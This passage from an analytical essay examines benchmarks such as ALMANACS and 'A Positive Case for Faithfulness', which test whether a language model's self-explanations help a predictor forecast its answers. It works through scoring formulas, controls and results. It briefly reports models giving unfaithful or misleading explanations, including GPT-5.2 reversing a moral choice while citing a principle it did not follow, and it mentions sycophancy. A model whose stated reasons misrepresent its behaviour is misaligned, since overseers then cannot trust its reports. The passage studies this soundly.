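To examine whether their questions are non-objective in practice, Mills and colleagues measured how far apart the two target models' answers were for each template, and the rank correlation between them. The rank correlation compares the order of the questions when sorted by each model's probability of "yes". It is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

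The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose that on four versions of the ventilator question one target gives "yes" probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and the other gives 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45. The answers are 0.40 apart on average, and the two targets would give opposite verdicts every time. Yet the rank correlation is 1, because the same changes to the story raise or lower both probabilities together. If instead one target gives 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 and the other gives these numbers in reverse, the rank correlation is −1, although the answers are only 0.02 apart on average.

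The rank correlation is probably the more useful of the two for judging the benchmark. A predictor without explanations can learn a target's general level from the training answers, but it still has to work out how the target's answers change with the phrases. If two models' answers change in the same way, a predictor can work this out from knowledge of either model.

The distribution of rank correlations has two peaks, and many templates show moderate or high agreement between the target models. Even moderate agreement matters, because at a linear correlation of 0.7, one model's answers account for about half of the variation in the other's (0.7² = 0.49). An average over all templates would hide the difference between questions on which the models' answers have little relation and questions on which they largely rise and fall together.

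Mills and colleagues compare their questions with ordinary capability tests. Their design has a clear advantage because it doesn't limit how much accurate models can disagree. If two models each answer 90% of a yes/no test correctly, they can disagree on at most 20% of the questions, because every disagreement is an error by one of them. More accurate models can disagree even less. Without an answer key, two highly capable models can disagree on every question. Removing the limit doesn't guarantee disagreement, though, and the two peaks suggest that the targets disagree much more on some templates than on others.

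This is expected, since neither round of template selection compares one model with another. The first round tests whether a single target's answers vary, and they may vary in exactly the way every other model's do. If all models move the ventilator for a nurse but not for an arsonist, the template passes easily. The same round also removes some questions that differ sharply between models. If one target always says yes to a template and the other always says no, the answer depends entirely on the model, but the template is dropped for both because neither target's answers vary. Dropping it is reasonable in a test of explanations, because a predictor could learn such a habit from a handful of answers. But the selection then uses variation within a model as a proxy for variation between models, which is a different property.

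There was also some reason to expect GPT-4, the predictor in ALMANACS, to agree with the target models. Flan-Alpaca-GPT4-XL was trained partly on answers that GPT-4 wrote, and Vicuna on conversations between people and ChatGPT. If this training made the targets' opinion answers more like those of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 may be able to predict them from the answers it would give itself.

### Opinions that models share

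Newer models can agree on many questions that have no answer key. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five leading models from five companies. The scenarios included runaway trolleys, harmless taboo violations, and current controversies such as encryption backdoors and human embryo editing. With step-by-step reasoning off or at its minimum, all five models reached the same majority verdict on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, agreement was close to chance.

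Most of those 21 splits were four to one. Five models form ten pairs, of which six agree in a four-to-one split and four agree in a three-to-two split. Madur reports an average of 5.4 agreeing pairs, which implies about fifteen four-to-one splits and six three-to-two splits. So at least four of the five models gave the same verdict on about 94 of the 100 scenarios.

Suppose someone forecasts each model's verdict by taking the majority verdict of the other four and tossing a coin if they are tied. The forecasts are always right on the 79 unanimous scenarios. On the 15 scenarios with a single dissenter, they are right for every model except the dissenter. On the 6 scenarios that split three to two, they are right half the time for the three models in the majority and always wrong for the other two. The overall success rate is about 93% (79 + 15 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.3 = 92.8), without any information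 about the model in question.

The figure applies to this set of scenarios and can't be assumed to hold for ALMANACS. Madur, an independent researcher, wrote the scenarios alone and had no panel of ethicists check them. Half of them are variants of twenty basic stories. Some are famous thought experiments that will have appeared in every model's training data, whereas each ALMANACS question has five invented details and was selected for difficulty.

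The shared opinions are fairly simple. In *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families chose among six responses to a dilemma, each based on a different moral concern. All of them chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose sanctity or loyalty. A predictor given this information can guess what many models will do when a slot sets a patient's safety against loyalty to a colleague.

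Models may also agree on the reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the moral grounds that people and models selected for their judgments. The leading models agreed with one another more than the human annotators or a group of smaller open models did. Agreement between people and models was much lower, with an overlap of only 0.235 on the principles behind judgments about duty. Because the leading models were so similar, an explanation that cites one model's stated reasons could fit several of its competitors equally well. This is somewhat less of a problem for ALMANACS, because its targets are small open models, and the open models in that comparison were less alike.

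The earlier formula for the gain from a lesson in world knowledge, (2*a* − 1)*d*, applies here almost unchanged, because it requires only that the target usually gives a certain answer, whether or not that answer is true. Let *a* be the share of questions on which the target gives the *conventional* answer, the one most models give, and let *d* be the increase in the predictor's own share after a lesson in convention. On Madur's scenarios, the average model gave the majority answer about 95% of the time. If a lesson raised the predictor's share from 0.70 to 0.90, and the predictor and target departed from convention independently, the predictor's accuracy would improve by about 18 percentage points.

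A statement like "this model puts urgency above promises" may be true of both the target and most other models. One could test whether the explainer learned anything from examining this target by swapping in explanations of the other target and seeing whether they help as much.

### Choosing questions by disagreement

An obvious remedy is to select questions on which models are known to differ. Zhang and colleagues did this with their scenarios that force a choice between two values, although they were looking for flaws in the written rules that companies give their models. They scored every response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The disagreement on a question is then

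*D* = max(SD₁, SD₂),

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the first and second value. They kept questions with *D* of at least 1.5, which guarantees that some pair of models is at least three points apart, for example with one model neutral and another at an extreme.

Thinning out similar questions left 43,960 with high disagreement among all twelve models. Models from the same company also disagreed. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet disagreed strongly on 9,245 questions in a separately filtered set, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on 21,953. A benchmark could therefore be built from the many questions on which even closely related models disagree.

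Such a benchmark would need to select questions on which its own target models disagree. Over 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios showed significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, but twelve models form 66 pairs, and any particular pair may disagree on far fewer. Disagreement also does not prove that a model has a settled view, since a model that answered at random would often disagree with the others and look highly distinctive by this measure.

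ALMANACS could use part of this idea without adding questions. Since the two targets' agreement is known for each template, it could report the effect of explanations separately for templates with low and high agreement. An explanation that helped only where the targets agree would probably be conveying opinions they share.

### Questions that may have factual answers

Some of the sample questions in ALMANACS don't fit well with the rule that no answer should be correct, because they concern a model's capabilities or policies. An example of this type would be whether the model could read a handwritten prescription from a photograph. This has a correct answer, because a model either can process images or can't. That answer may differ between models, so the question is both objective and model-specific.

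A predictor can often answer a question about a model's abilities from general knowledge. For example, anyone who knows that small language models of 2023 worked with text alone can infer that such a model could not view images. This knowledge helps the predictor forecast the target model's answer if the target describes itself accurately, but misleads the predictor if the target claims an ability it lacks, as models sometimes do. General knowledge can also help with questions about policy. A developer's published rules may cover whether its model would give a patient's records to a stranger, and a predictor that has read those rules has an advantage that doesn't come from any explanation.

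Mills and colleagues treat some questions in these areas as having correct answers. They gave the target models separate capability tests to find out whether they were competent enough to be worth studying, and these tests score some moral questions and some questions about the model itself as right or wrong. This may be consistent, since it can be plain that one shouldn't poison a patient but unclear who should get the last ventilator. The topic alone therefore doesn't make a question non-objective. Whether it has a correct answer depends on the details in the slots, and with 759,375 combinations per template, some will produce a hard dilemma and others a question with an obvious answer. The ventilator question, for example, has an obvious answer if the arsonist is already dead and moving the ventilator harms nobody.

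### Difficulty or noise

Choosing the fifteen hardest templates raises a separate worry. Logistic regression may fail on them because the target follows a rule that the method can't express, like the rule about competence, or because the target's answers follow no rule that anyone could state. A small model's answer to a long, strange scenario may depend on the wording of a phrase or the order of the details. Such answers are repeatable, since the same question always yields the same probability, but for a predictor they are effectively noise.

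Selecting templates by difficulty doesn't distinguish a target that follows a complex rule from one that answers erratically. Suppose logistic regression explains 30% of the variation in the target's answers on each of two templates, so both look equally hard. On the first, a statable rule involving several slots accounts for another 60%, and the remaining 10% is erratic. On the second, such a rule accounts for only 5%, and 65% is erratic. A perfect account of the target's rules would let a predictor explain 90% of the variation on the first template but only 35% on the second. If templates differ mainly in how erratic the target is, choosing the hardest ones will fill the benchmark with questions on which even an excellent explanation can do little. This would matter a great deal for a null result like the one in ALMANACS, where explanations on average failed to improve the forecasts.

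Noise also lowers the correlation between the two targets' answers, even if their underlying opinions are identical. If half of the variation in each target's answers is erratic, and the erratic parts are unrelated, a perfect correlation between their opinions will appear as 0.5. On some templates with low agreement, the targets may therefore differ in how they weigh the considerations, while on others one or both may be unstable.

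Mills and colleagues cite evidence on how ability relates to difficulty to argue that the targets are not hard to predict merely because they are weak. Their capability tests are also relevant, because if incompetence were the main source of difficulty, a target should be hardest to predict on the topics where it scores worst. Such evidence helps to rule out the simplest version of the objection, that the models do not understand the questions at all. It is less conclusive about erratic answers, because a model can pass a test of plain questions on a topic and still respond erratically to a scenario with five unusual details. The selection also works on individual templates, so a target that is competent on a topic as a whole may still be erratic on the fifteen templates selected.

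Rewording the selected questions without changing their meaning would be a more direct check. If rewording changes the target's answer about as much as changing a slot does, the template mostly measures noise. Madur ran a small test of this kind on the five leading models, with ten scenarios in two wordings each, and every model gave the same verdict on at least nine of the ten pairs. Larger changes have larger effects. *From Stability to Inconsistency* found that answers shifted when a dilemma was presented as a statement to agree with instead of a multiple-choice question. The size of the shift varied between models, and GPT-4o was the most consistent and Llama-3-70B the least. The ALMANACS targets are far smaller than any of these models, and their templates were selected because the targets' answers to them were the hardest to predict, so the targets' stability would have to be measured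 on those templates.

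## What ALMANACS found and what its null result shows

In the ALMANACS experiment, GPT-4 had to forecast the answers of Flan-Alpaca-GPT4-XL and Vicuna-7B (version 1.3) from only the ten training questions most similar to each test question, together with the target's answers to them. In the no-explanation control it had nothing else to go on. In the other conditions, each of the ten examples also came with one of four kinds of explanation:

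- A *counterfactual* is a similar question to which the target gave a different answer.
- A *rationalization* is the target's own account, in ordinary language, of why it answered as it did.
- An *attention* explanation lists the words that the network weighted most heavily when it combined information from different parts of the question.
- *Integrated Gradients* lists the words that contributed most to the answer, which it estimates by moving from a blank input to the real one in small steps and adding up the output's response to each word.

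Only attention and Integrated Gradients draw directly on the network's internals. Anyone who can put questions to the target could produce the other two.

### Scoring a forecast

Mills and colleagues scored the forecasts by *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the target gives "yes" a probability of *y* and the predictor forecasts *ŷ*, the score is

KL = *y* ln(*y*/*ŷ*) + (1 − *y*) ln((1 − *y*)/(1 − *ŷ*)).

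A perfect forecast scores zero, and higher scores are worse. Suppose the target's probability is 0.80 and the forecast is 0.60. The first term is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.230 and the second is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.139, so the score is about 0.09.

The measure penalizes overconfidence heavily. A forecast of 0.99 scores 1.61 when the target's probability is 0.50, and averaging that score with those of fifteen perfect forecasts gives 0.10. An explanation could therefore improve most forecasts and still worsen the mean by occasionally making the predictor overconfident.

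A mean score also depends on how much the target's answers vary. A predictor that ignores the questions and always forecasts 0.50 will score 0.08 if the target's probability is always either 0.30 or 0.70, and 0.19 if the target's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A lower score for one target than for another therefore doesn't mean that the predictor modeled its behavior better. The useful comparison is between forecasts for the same target with and without explanations.

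### Scores with and without explanations

Without explanations, GPT-4's mean score was 0.10 for Flan-Alpaca and 0.08 for Vicuna. With explanations, the means ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 for Flan-Alpaca and from 0.08 to 0.10 for Vicuna, so the best result was an improvement of 0.01 for Flan-Alpaca and the worst was a decline of 0.02 for Vicuna. Because the scores are rounded, the actual improvement could be anything from almost zero to 0.02. For a target probability of 0.80, improving the score from 0.10 to 0.09 corresponds to moving the forecast from 0.59 to 0.60. Mills and colleagues concluded that, averaged over all topics, no kind of explanation did better than the control.

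ALMANACS also reports rank correlations between forecasts and answers, but the per-topic rows are identical for the two target models. This is probably a copying error, so the KL scores are safer evidence.

The exception was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Explanations did lower the score on this topic. One possible reason is that sycophantic answers depend on a single detail, the user's stated opinion, which a short list of influential words can identify. But twelve topics, two targets and four kinds of explanation make 96 comparisons, and some would favour the explanations by chance. Comparisons within a topic also aren't independent, because they share a control. If GPT-4 did unusually badly without explanations on one topic, several kinds of explanation would look good there at once. Each topic also has only fifteen templates, so a few odd scenarios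 can shift its mean.

### Two checks on the predictor

The null result could simply mean that GPT-4 was bad at using explanations. Mills and colleagues tested this with a synthetic target, a simple linear model that they could explain usefully because they knew how it worked. GPT-4 scored 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with one useful explanation and 0.16 with another. The table converts these scores, and those of the two controls, into forecasts, assuming that the target's probability is 0.80 and that the forecasts are too low.

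| Condition | Mean score | Forecast with this score |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic target, no explanation | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Synthetic target, weaker explanation | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Synthetic target, stronger explanation | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Flan-Alpaca, no explanation | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Vicuna, no explanation | 0.08 | 0.61 |

The explanations reduced the error on the synthetic target by 44% and 70%. Similar reductions in the main experiment would have lowered Flan-Alpaca's score from 0.10 to about 0.06 or 0.03, which would have been easy to see. However, the synthetic target left more room for improvement.

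In the other check, ten people made forecasts in place of GPT-4 for 1,848 prompts. Their results were broadly similar to GPT-4's, with exceptions on hiring decisions. An even spread over twelve topics and five conditions would give only about 31 prompts per combination, so these exceptions may be due to chance. The sample is also too small to confirm a difference of 0.01, but it would probably have revealed a large benefit that GPT-4 missed.

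### Could GPT-4 use the explanations?

The synthetic check shows that GPT-4 could apply at least some explanations, and the human check makes it less likely that the failure was peculiar to GPT-4. Neither shows that GPT-4 used the explanations in the main experiment. In the synthetic check, GPT-4 had no prior expectations about the invented linear model, so the explanation was the best guide available. On a question about the last free ventilator, GPT-4 may instead predict the decision it would judge right, whatever the explanation contains.

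Experiments by Poché and colleagues suggest that language models sometimes behave this way. One task was to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart by their biographies. One explanation method linked dentists to words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as words that count against the dentist class. The first explanation is more informative, but the predictor's mean score was 0.712 with either method. Explicitly telling predictors to simulate the target generally made their forecasts worse.

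The same predictors could use explanations when they had to. In another version of the test, Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that a predictor could no longer answer by recognising a surgeon's biography. They then tried an explanation that only revealed which real class each label stood for. It contained nothing about how the target worked, but it beat every other concept-based explanation because the predictors used it to identify the classes.

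These predictors were much smaller than GPT-4 is thought to be, and their tasks had known correct answers, which makes an explanation easier to ignore. Poché and colleagues saw the clearest gains on hard tasks, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance. ALMANACS questions are also hard to predict, so GPT-4 was probably less likely to ignore the explanations than a predictor classifying film reviews. I expect habit and prior opinion to explain part of the null result, but probably not all of it.

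### How much the explanations had to offer

Each counterfactual is a real question with the target's real answer, so it contains information about the target. But the ten examples contain the same kind of information, so a counterfactual mostly amounts to an extra example. It can also mislead the predictor. Suppose the target's answers average 0.80 on the ten examples and 0.30 on the ten counterfactuals. A predictor that averages all twenty will forecast 0.55. If the target's answer to the test question is 0.80, the counterfactuals have worsened the score from 0 to 0.14.

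Word lists built from attention weights can show that "volunteer" mattered in the ventilator question, but not whether it pushed the target towards yes or no, because attention weights are never negative. Even when a list gives the direction, a word's influence on one question may not carry over to a question with other details. A rationalization depends on how well a small model can explain its own behavior. Even an accurate one, such as one that cites the value of saving a life, may give GPT-4 no information beyond what it would have assumed anyway.

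A later experiment, in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, supports the suspicion about word lists. GPT-5-mini was given a model's answer to one question about a passage and predicted the same model's answer to another. The experiment used 1,204 such question pairs and three target models with seven or eight billion parameters. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the share of predictions that exactly matched the target model's answer.

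| Explanation of the first answer | Average change |
|---|---|
| Most influential word | −0.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +13.8 |
| Most influential sentence and its top word | +8.6 |
| Selected evidence, rewritten fluently by another model | +2.1 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +21.5 |

Single words did not help this newer predictor either, although a different method selected them. Justifications written after the answer, the closest match to ALMANACS's rationalizations, helped a little. Adding a word to the most influential sentence reduced the gain from 13.8 to 8.6 points. An ideal reader could have ignored the extra word, so some of the variation in the table comes from how the predictor handles an explanation rather than from what it contains.

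The large gains don't show that ALMANACS would have succeeded with better explanations, because the passages contain the correct answers. One question was about the founding date of the Office of Eastern Medicine, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. GPT-5-mini first forecast that the target would give a date. After reading the target's reasoning, which pointed out the mismatch, it correctly forecast that the target would decline to answer. A careful reader could have noticed the mismatch from the passage alone. Llama's reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's forecasts of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and its forecasts of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama.

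### Whether ten examples were enough

The ten examples may already have provided GPT-4 with most of the information anyone could learn about the target, leaving the explanations little to add. Neither check tests this possibility.

The examples were less similar to the test question than "nearest" suggests. If the fifteen phrases for each of the five slots are equally common, about 19 of the 500 training questions will share at least two phrases with a given test question, and only one or two will share three or more. Most of the ten nearest examples will therefore differ from the test question in about three of the five slots. Similar phrases make some examples closer than this count implies, while phrases that appear only in test questions make examples more distant. GPT-4 could learn from the examples roughly how often the target model answers yes, but they would seldom show how it responds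 to the test question's particular combination of phrases, which a good explanation could in principle have done.

It could not have done so if the target's answers were merely erratic, because the examples would already show what little is predictable.

Varying the number of examples would help distinguish these possibilities. If explanations lowered the score when GPT-4 had two examples but not when it had ten, they contained information that the other eight examples also supplied. If they made no difference even with two examples, redundancy is unlikely to be why they didn't help.

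The word lists probably failed because they contained little that a predictor could apply to a new question, and the counterfactuals because they largely repeated what the examples showed. It is less clear why the rationalizations failed, since they could have been uninformative, unfaithful or ignored. The null result is good evidence that these four kinds of explanation, in this form, gave GPT-4 little practical help. It is much weaker evidence that they were unfaithful, because an accurate explanation of one answer can be useless for predicting another.

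### A result from 2023

The ALMANACS scores come from two small models and a predictor that are now three years old. Nobody appears to have published a rerun or extension of the benchmark with models from 2025 or 2026. Poché and colleagues cite it, but they replicated a different test, ConSim. Newer models may explain themselves better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations raised a predictor's accuracy by about four percentage points for one small Qwen 3 model and five for another. That result comes from a different test, so it doesn't overturn the ALMANACS scores or show what a rerun would find.

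A rerun would be more informative if it included an explanation known to be true for questions like the benchmark's. Experimenters could train a target to follow a rule in the hospital scenarios, such as obeying officials only in their own field, confirm that it does so, and give the predictor that rule as the explanation. If the forecasts improved, that would show the predictor can use a true explanation even when it also has examples and prior expectations, and a word list's failure on the same questions would be evidence against the word list. If the forecasts did not improve, a null result for any other explanation would be stronger evidence of a problem with the predictor than with the explainer.

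## Predicting a model's answers to related questions

In ALMANACS, the predictor read explanations for ten questions that mostly shared only a few details with the question whose answer it had to forecast. In another kind of test, the predictor reads a single explanation of one of the target's answers and then forecasts the target's answer to a follow-up question, as in Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test. The result depends heavily on how the experimenters choose the follow-up questions.

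### Generality and precision

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich containing bacon, in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer. Although the explanation was reasonable about Morocco, it was misleading about how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

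For each explanation, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote six or ten follow-up questions that a reader should be able to answer on the model's behalf. A predictor then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. If it did, the follow-up was *simulatable*, and if it didn't, the predictor abstained. Chen and colleagues defined two measures on the simulatable follow-ups:

- *Simulation precision* is the share on which the predictor's forecast matches the model's actual answer.
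- *Simulation generality* is one minus the average similarity between pairs of follow-ups, for example the share of words that two questions have in common.

Suppose a predictor abstains on four of ten follow-up questions and forecasts five of the other six answers correctly. Its precision is 5/6, or 83%, because abstentions don't count. Generality measures how varied those six questions are. The two measures were almost uncorrelated, so explanations with more varied implications were about as reliable as others.

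The experiment used a factual task and a preference task. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that require several facts, such as whether a pear would sink in water. Stanford Human Preference consists of online forum posts with two replies each, and the model must choose the more helpful reply. People made the forecasts on StrategyQA. GPT-4 made them on the preference task, because people agreed poorly with one another and GPT-4 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The table gives precision in percent.

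| | StrategyQA | Human preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reasoning before the answer | 77.3 | 86.3 |
| GPT-3.5, explanation after the answer | 76.8 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4, reasoning before the answer | 81.1 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4, explanation after the answer | 83.9 | 91.5 |
| Average precision | 79.8 | 89.0 |
| Models' average accuracy on the task | 75.9 | 66.7 |

The models were less accurate on the preference task, but their explanations were more precise there. Chen and colleagues conclude that task difficulty doesn't determine precision, and suggest that the complexity of the model's decision process matters more.

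They did not run a control without explanations, but the last row roughly indicates how well a predictor could have done without them. Someone who gave the correct answer to every original StrategyQA question would match the models 75.9% of the time, only four points below the average precision. On the preference task, the same strategy would match 66.7% of the time, 22 points below the average precision. The comparison is loose because the follow-ups are different questions and may be easier, but it suggests that knowledge of the world could account for most of the score on the factual task.

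The larger margin on the preference task has its own weakness, because GPT-4 can forecast its own choices well by picking the reply it prefers. Some choices are also obvious to anyone. In a sample question from the prompts, someone asks how to add blueberries to a pound cake. One reply explains how to coat the berries in flour, and the writer of the other says only that they would like to know too.

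Chen and colleagues tested whether precision can distinguish good explanations from bad ones. They took StrategyQA questions that the models had answered correctly and made the models justify the wrong answer instead. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Precision therefore depends on what an explanation says, but the test cannot show whether the explanation has to be about the model, because the normal explanations argued for true conclusions and the forced ones for false conclusions. A model that usually answers correctly will agree more often with forecasts drawn from true explanations, however it arrives at its answers.

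### The hummingbird, the pea and the dollar bill

A follow-up question can depend on facts that the explanation doesn't mention. The prompt that tells a language model how to write follow-ups contains a demonstration of this. The original question is whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a single pea on it. The model's answer is no, and its explanation is that the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The follow-up is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. The predicted answer in the demonstration is "yes", because a dollar bill also weighs about 1 gram.

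The stated reasoning is to compare the two weights, but it doesn't include the weight of a dollar bill. If the model estimates that a bill weighs a tenth of a gram, it will answer "no" while following its stated reasoning exactly. The forecast will then be wrong, and the explanation will score badly despite being accurate. Conversely, a model that has memorized the correct answer and never compares weights will match the forecast, so an inaccurate explanation can score well.

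Chen and colleagues recognised that people and models may hold different beliefs, but considered it too slow and difficult to find out what the model believed for every follow-up question. They told predictors to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant, even where it was wrong, and to fill the gaps with ordinary human knowledge. This rule is practical, but it makes precision depend partly on whether the model and the predictor agree on the facts. Suppose a model always follows its stated reasoning, but every follow-up also requires one fact that the explanation doesn't state. If the model and the predictor agree on that fact 80% of the time, and disagreement always reverses the answer, precision will be 80%, about the StrategyQA average, even though every explanation is faithful.

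Other demonstrations in the prompts avoid the problem. In one, the model's explanation gives the length of *Swan Lake* as 45 minutes and that of a heart operation as three to six hours. The follow-up question is whether one could watch the ballet twice during the operation. The explanation includes both durations, so the predictor needs only arithmetic.

Explanations that contain errors can make even better tests. In one demonstration, a model claims that an elephant weighs about one pound and therefore could not easily defeat a macaque. If predictors are then asked whether the model thinks an elephant can defeat a tiger, those who rely on zoology will say yes, while those who rely on the explanation will say no. Knowing the correct answer doesn't help predict what a model will say if it believes elephants weigh one pound. An experimenter could select follow-up questions on which the explanation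 and the truth imply different answers, and score those separately.

### Real records in place of invented questions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues designed a larger test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They cite the dollar bill question as a follow-up that tests a model's world knowledge more than its explanation. To avoid such follow-ups, they took both the original and follow-up questions from existing data.

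Six of the seven datasets consist of records about people. The target model must predict whether a patient has heart disease, whether a woman has diabetes, whether breast cancer has returned, whether an employee will soon leave, whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994, or whether a bank's customer opened a savings account. The records have 8 to 13 features, such as age, blood pressure or occupation, and the two records in a pair differ in at most two of them. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one of two groups. Its questions have no true labels, and paired dilemmas differ in the number of people of each type.

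Real records rarely describe impossible people, whereas inventing a follow-up by automatically editing a single feature can produce a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. Both real records also list the same features, so the follow-up seldom introduces a subject as unrelated to the explanation as the dollar bill was to the hummingbird.

The study sampled 1,000 pairs from each dataset, 7,000 in all, and tested 18 targets from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five language models acted as predictors. Each saw the original record, the target's answer and the new record, and predicted the target's answer to the new record once without the target's explanation and once with it. The prompts described the target as a doctor or an analyst whose views might differ from the predictor's. This description may have discouraged the predictors from using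 what they knew about language models.

For the six sets of records, the researchers also selected neighbouring records so that both true labels were well represented. If almost all of a patient's neighbours were healthy, a predictor could do well by always guessing that a reasonably accurate target would answer "healthy". Even with this selection, a predictor who knew all the true labels would match the target as often as the target was right. Hase and Bansal balanced their test cases differently in 2020, so that the network was right on half of them.

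### Normalized Simulatability Gain

An explanation has less room to help when the predictor already does well without it. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible. If *A*₀ is the predictors' average accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ their accuracy with them, the *Normalized Simulatability Gain*, or NSG, is

NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀)/(1 − *A*₀).

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.75 to 0.80, the NSG is 0.05/0.25 = 0.20, so the explanations removed a fifth of the errors. An increase from 0.90 to 0.92 also gives 0.20. An NSG of 1 means the forecasts became perfect, and a negative value means the explanations made them worse.

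All 18 targets had a positive NSG. The lowest was 11.0%, for the smallest Qwen 3 model, whose explanations raised accuracy from 65.7% to 69.5%. The highest was 36.5%, for Gemma 3 4B, where accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 28.4%. Larger Qwen 3 models scored higher, but the companies' closed models showed no clear trend.

Perfect prediction was impossible because the target models sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. The researchers estimated that a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured NSG was about 35% for both, so most of the remaining errors have other causes.

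NSG varied more across datasets than across targets. It averaged 42.8% on the diabetes records and 6.0% on Moral Machines. For Gemma 3 12B on Moral Machines it was −30.4%, so reading that model's explanations made the forecasts considerably worse. The low average on Moral Machines could have several causes. The dataset has no true labels, and explanations may help mainly when they can teach known facts about a subject. Its pairs also came from a different procedure, and models may be worse at explaining moral choices.

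The study calls an explanation *highly misleading* if all five forecasts are wrong after the predictors read it. Among ten targets, the rate of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it avoided taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

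The definition doesn't require the explanation to have caused the errors, so it also counts cases the predictors would have got wrong anyway. The rates are still far higher than chance would produce. Five predictors, each right 80% of the time and with independent errors, would all be wrong in only 0.03% of cases (0.2⁵). Some pairs are harder than others, which raises this figure, but the predictors probably also share expectations about what a doctor or an analyst would say.

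### Explanations that stop the predictor changing its mind

Part of the gain comes from reducing a bias in the predictors, which tend to predict a different answer when something in a record has changed. On pairs where the target gave the same answer twice, the predictors wrongly predicted a different answer in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation, and in 12% to 20% with it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* rightly presents this reduction as a benefit of explanations, but it leaves open how much an explanation has to reveal about the target to produce it.

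Let *s* be the share of pairs on which the target gives the same answer twice. Then

gain = *s* × (fall in false changes) + (1 − *s*) × (rise in changes correctly forecast).

With Qwen3-32B as the predictor, the false-change rate fell by 18.4 points and overall accuracy rose by 11.9. If *s* is 0.65, the first term is 12.0 points, slightly more than the whole gain, and the predictor would have become no better at forecasting when the target changes its answer. The result for gpt-oss-20b is almost the same, and for Gemma 3 27B the first term would account for 10.0 of the 11.3 points. The paired records are so similar that *s* could plausibly be 0.65 or more.

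Any text that argues persuasively for the original answer could produce such an improvement, because a predictor given good reasons for "no recurrence" is less likely to abandon that answer over a small change. A predictor that always repeated the target's first answer would never wrongly predict a change, and it wouldn't need an explanation. Its accuracy, *s*, would be a useful baseline to report beside the others.

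With other follow-up questions, the bias can go the opposite way. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found that predictors tended to repeat the target's original answer too often, and that explanations made them more willing to forecast a change, especially when the original answer was wrong. How much the explanations helped depended on how the experimenters built the follow-up questions and who made the forecasts. Explanations also helped in the other study, but there they discouraged predictors from forecasting a change.

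### Swapping explanations between models

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would help the predictor as much as the target's own. In this cross-model control, they replaced the target's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the original question. The predictor still had to forecast the target's answer to the second record. For instance, if GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answer that an employee will leave, the predictor can use Sonnet's explanation to forecast GPT-5.2's next answer.

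The main comparison includes up to three of the strongest models from each family. The table gives their average NSG with each kind of explanation, the difference with its 95% interval, and the share of the gain that remains after the swap.

| Target's family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference, in points | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) | 91% |
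| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) | 92% |

The target's own explanation was better in every family, but only slightly. Because the predictors were already right about 72% of the time without explanations, a difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points in NSG means about 5 to 12 more correct predictions per thousand. About nine tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model whose only connection to the target was one matching answer.

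According to the paper's main text, this comparison excludes predictors from both the target's family and the explainer's family, but the appendix's formula for swapped explanations excludes only those from the explainer's family. If the formula is right, the two columns average over different sets of predictors. The predictors' accuracy with explanations ranges from 77% to 84%, so this difference could shift an average by as much as the advantage itself, though probably not in the same direction for all five families.

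### Knowledge of medicine or knowledge of the model

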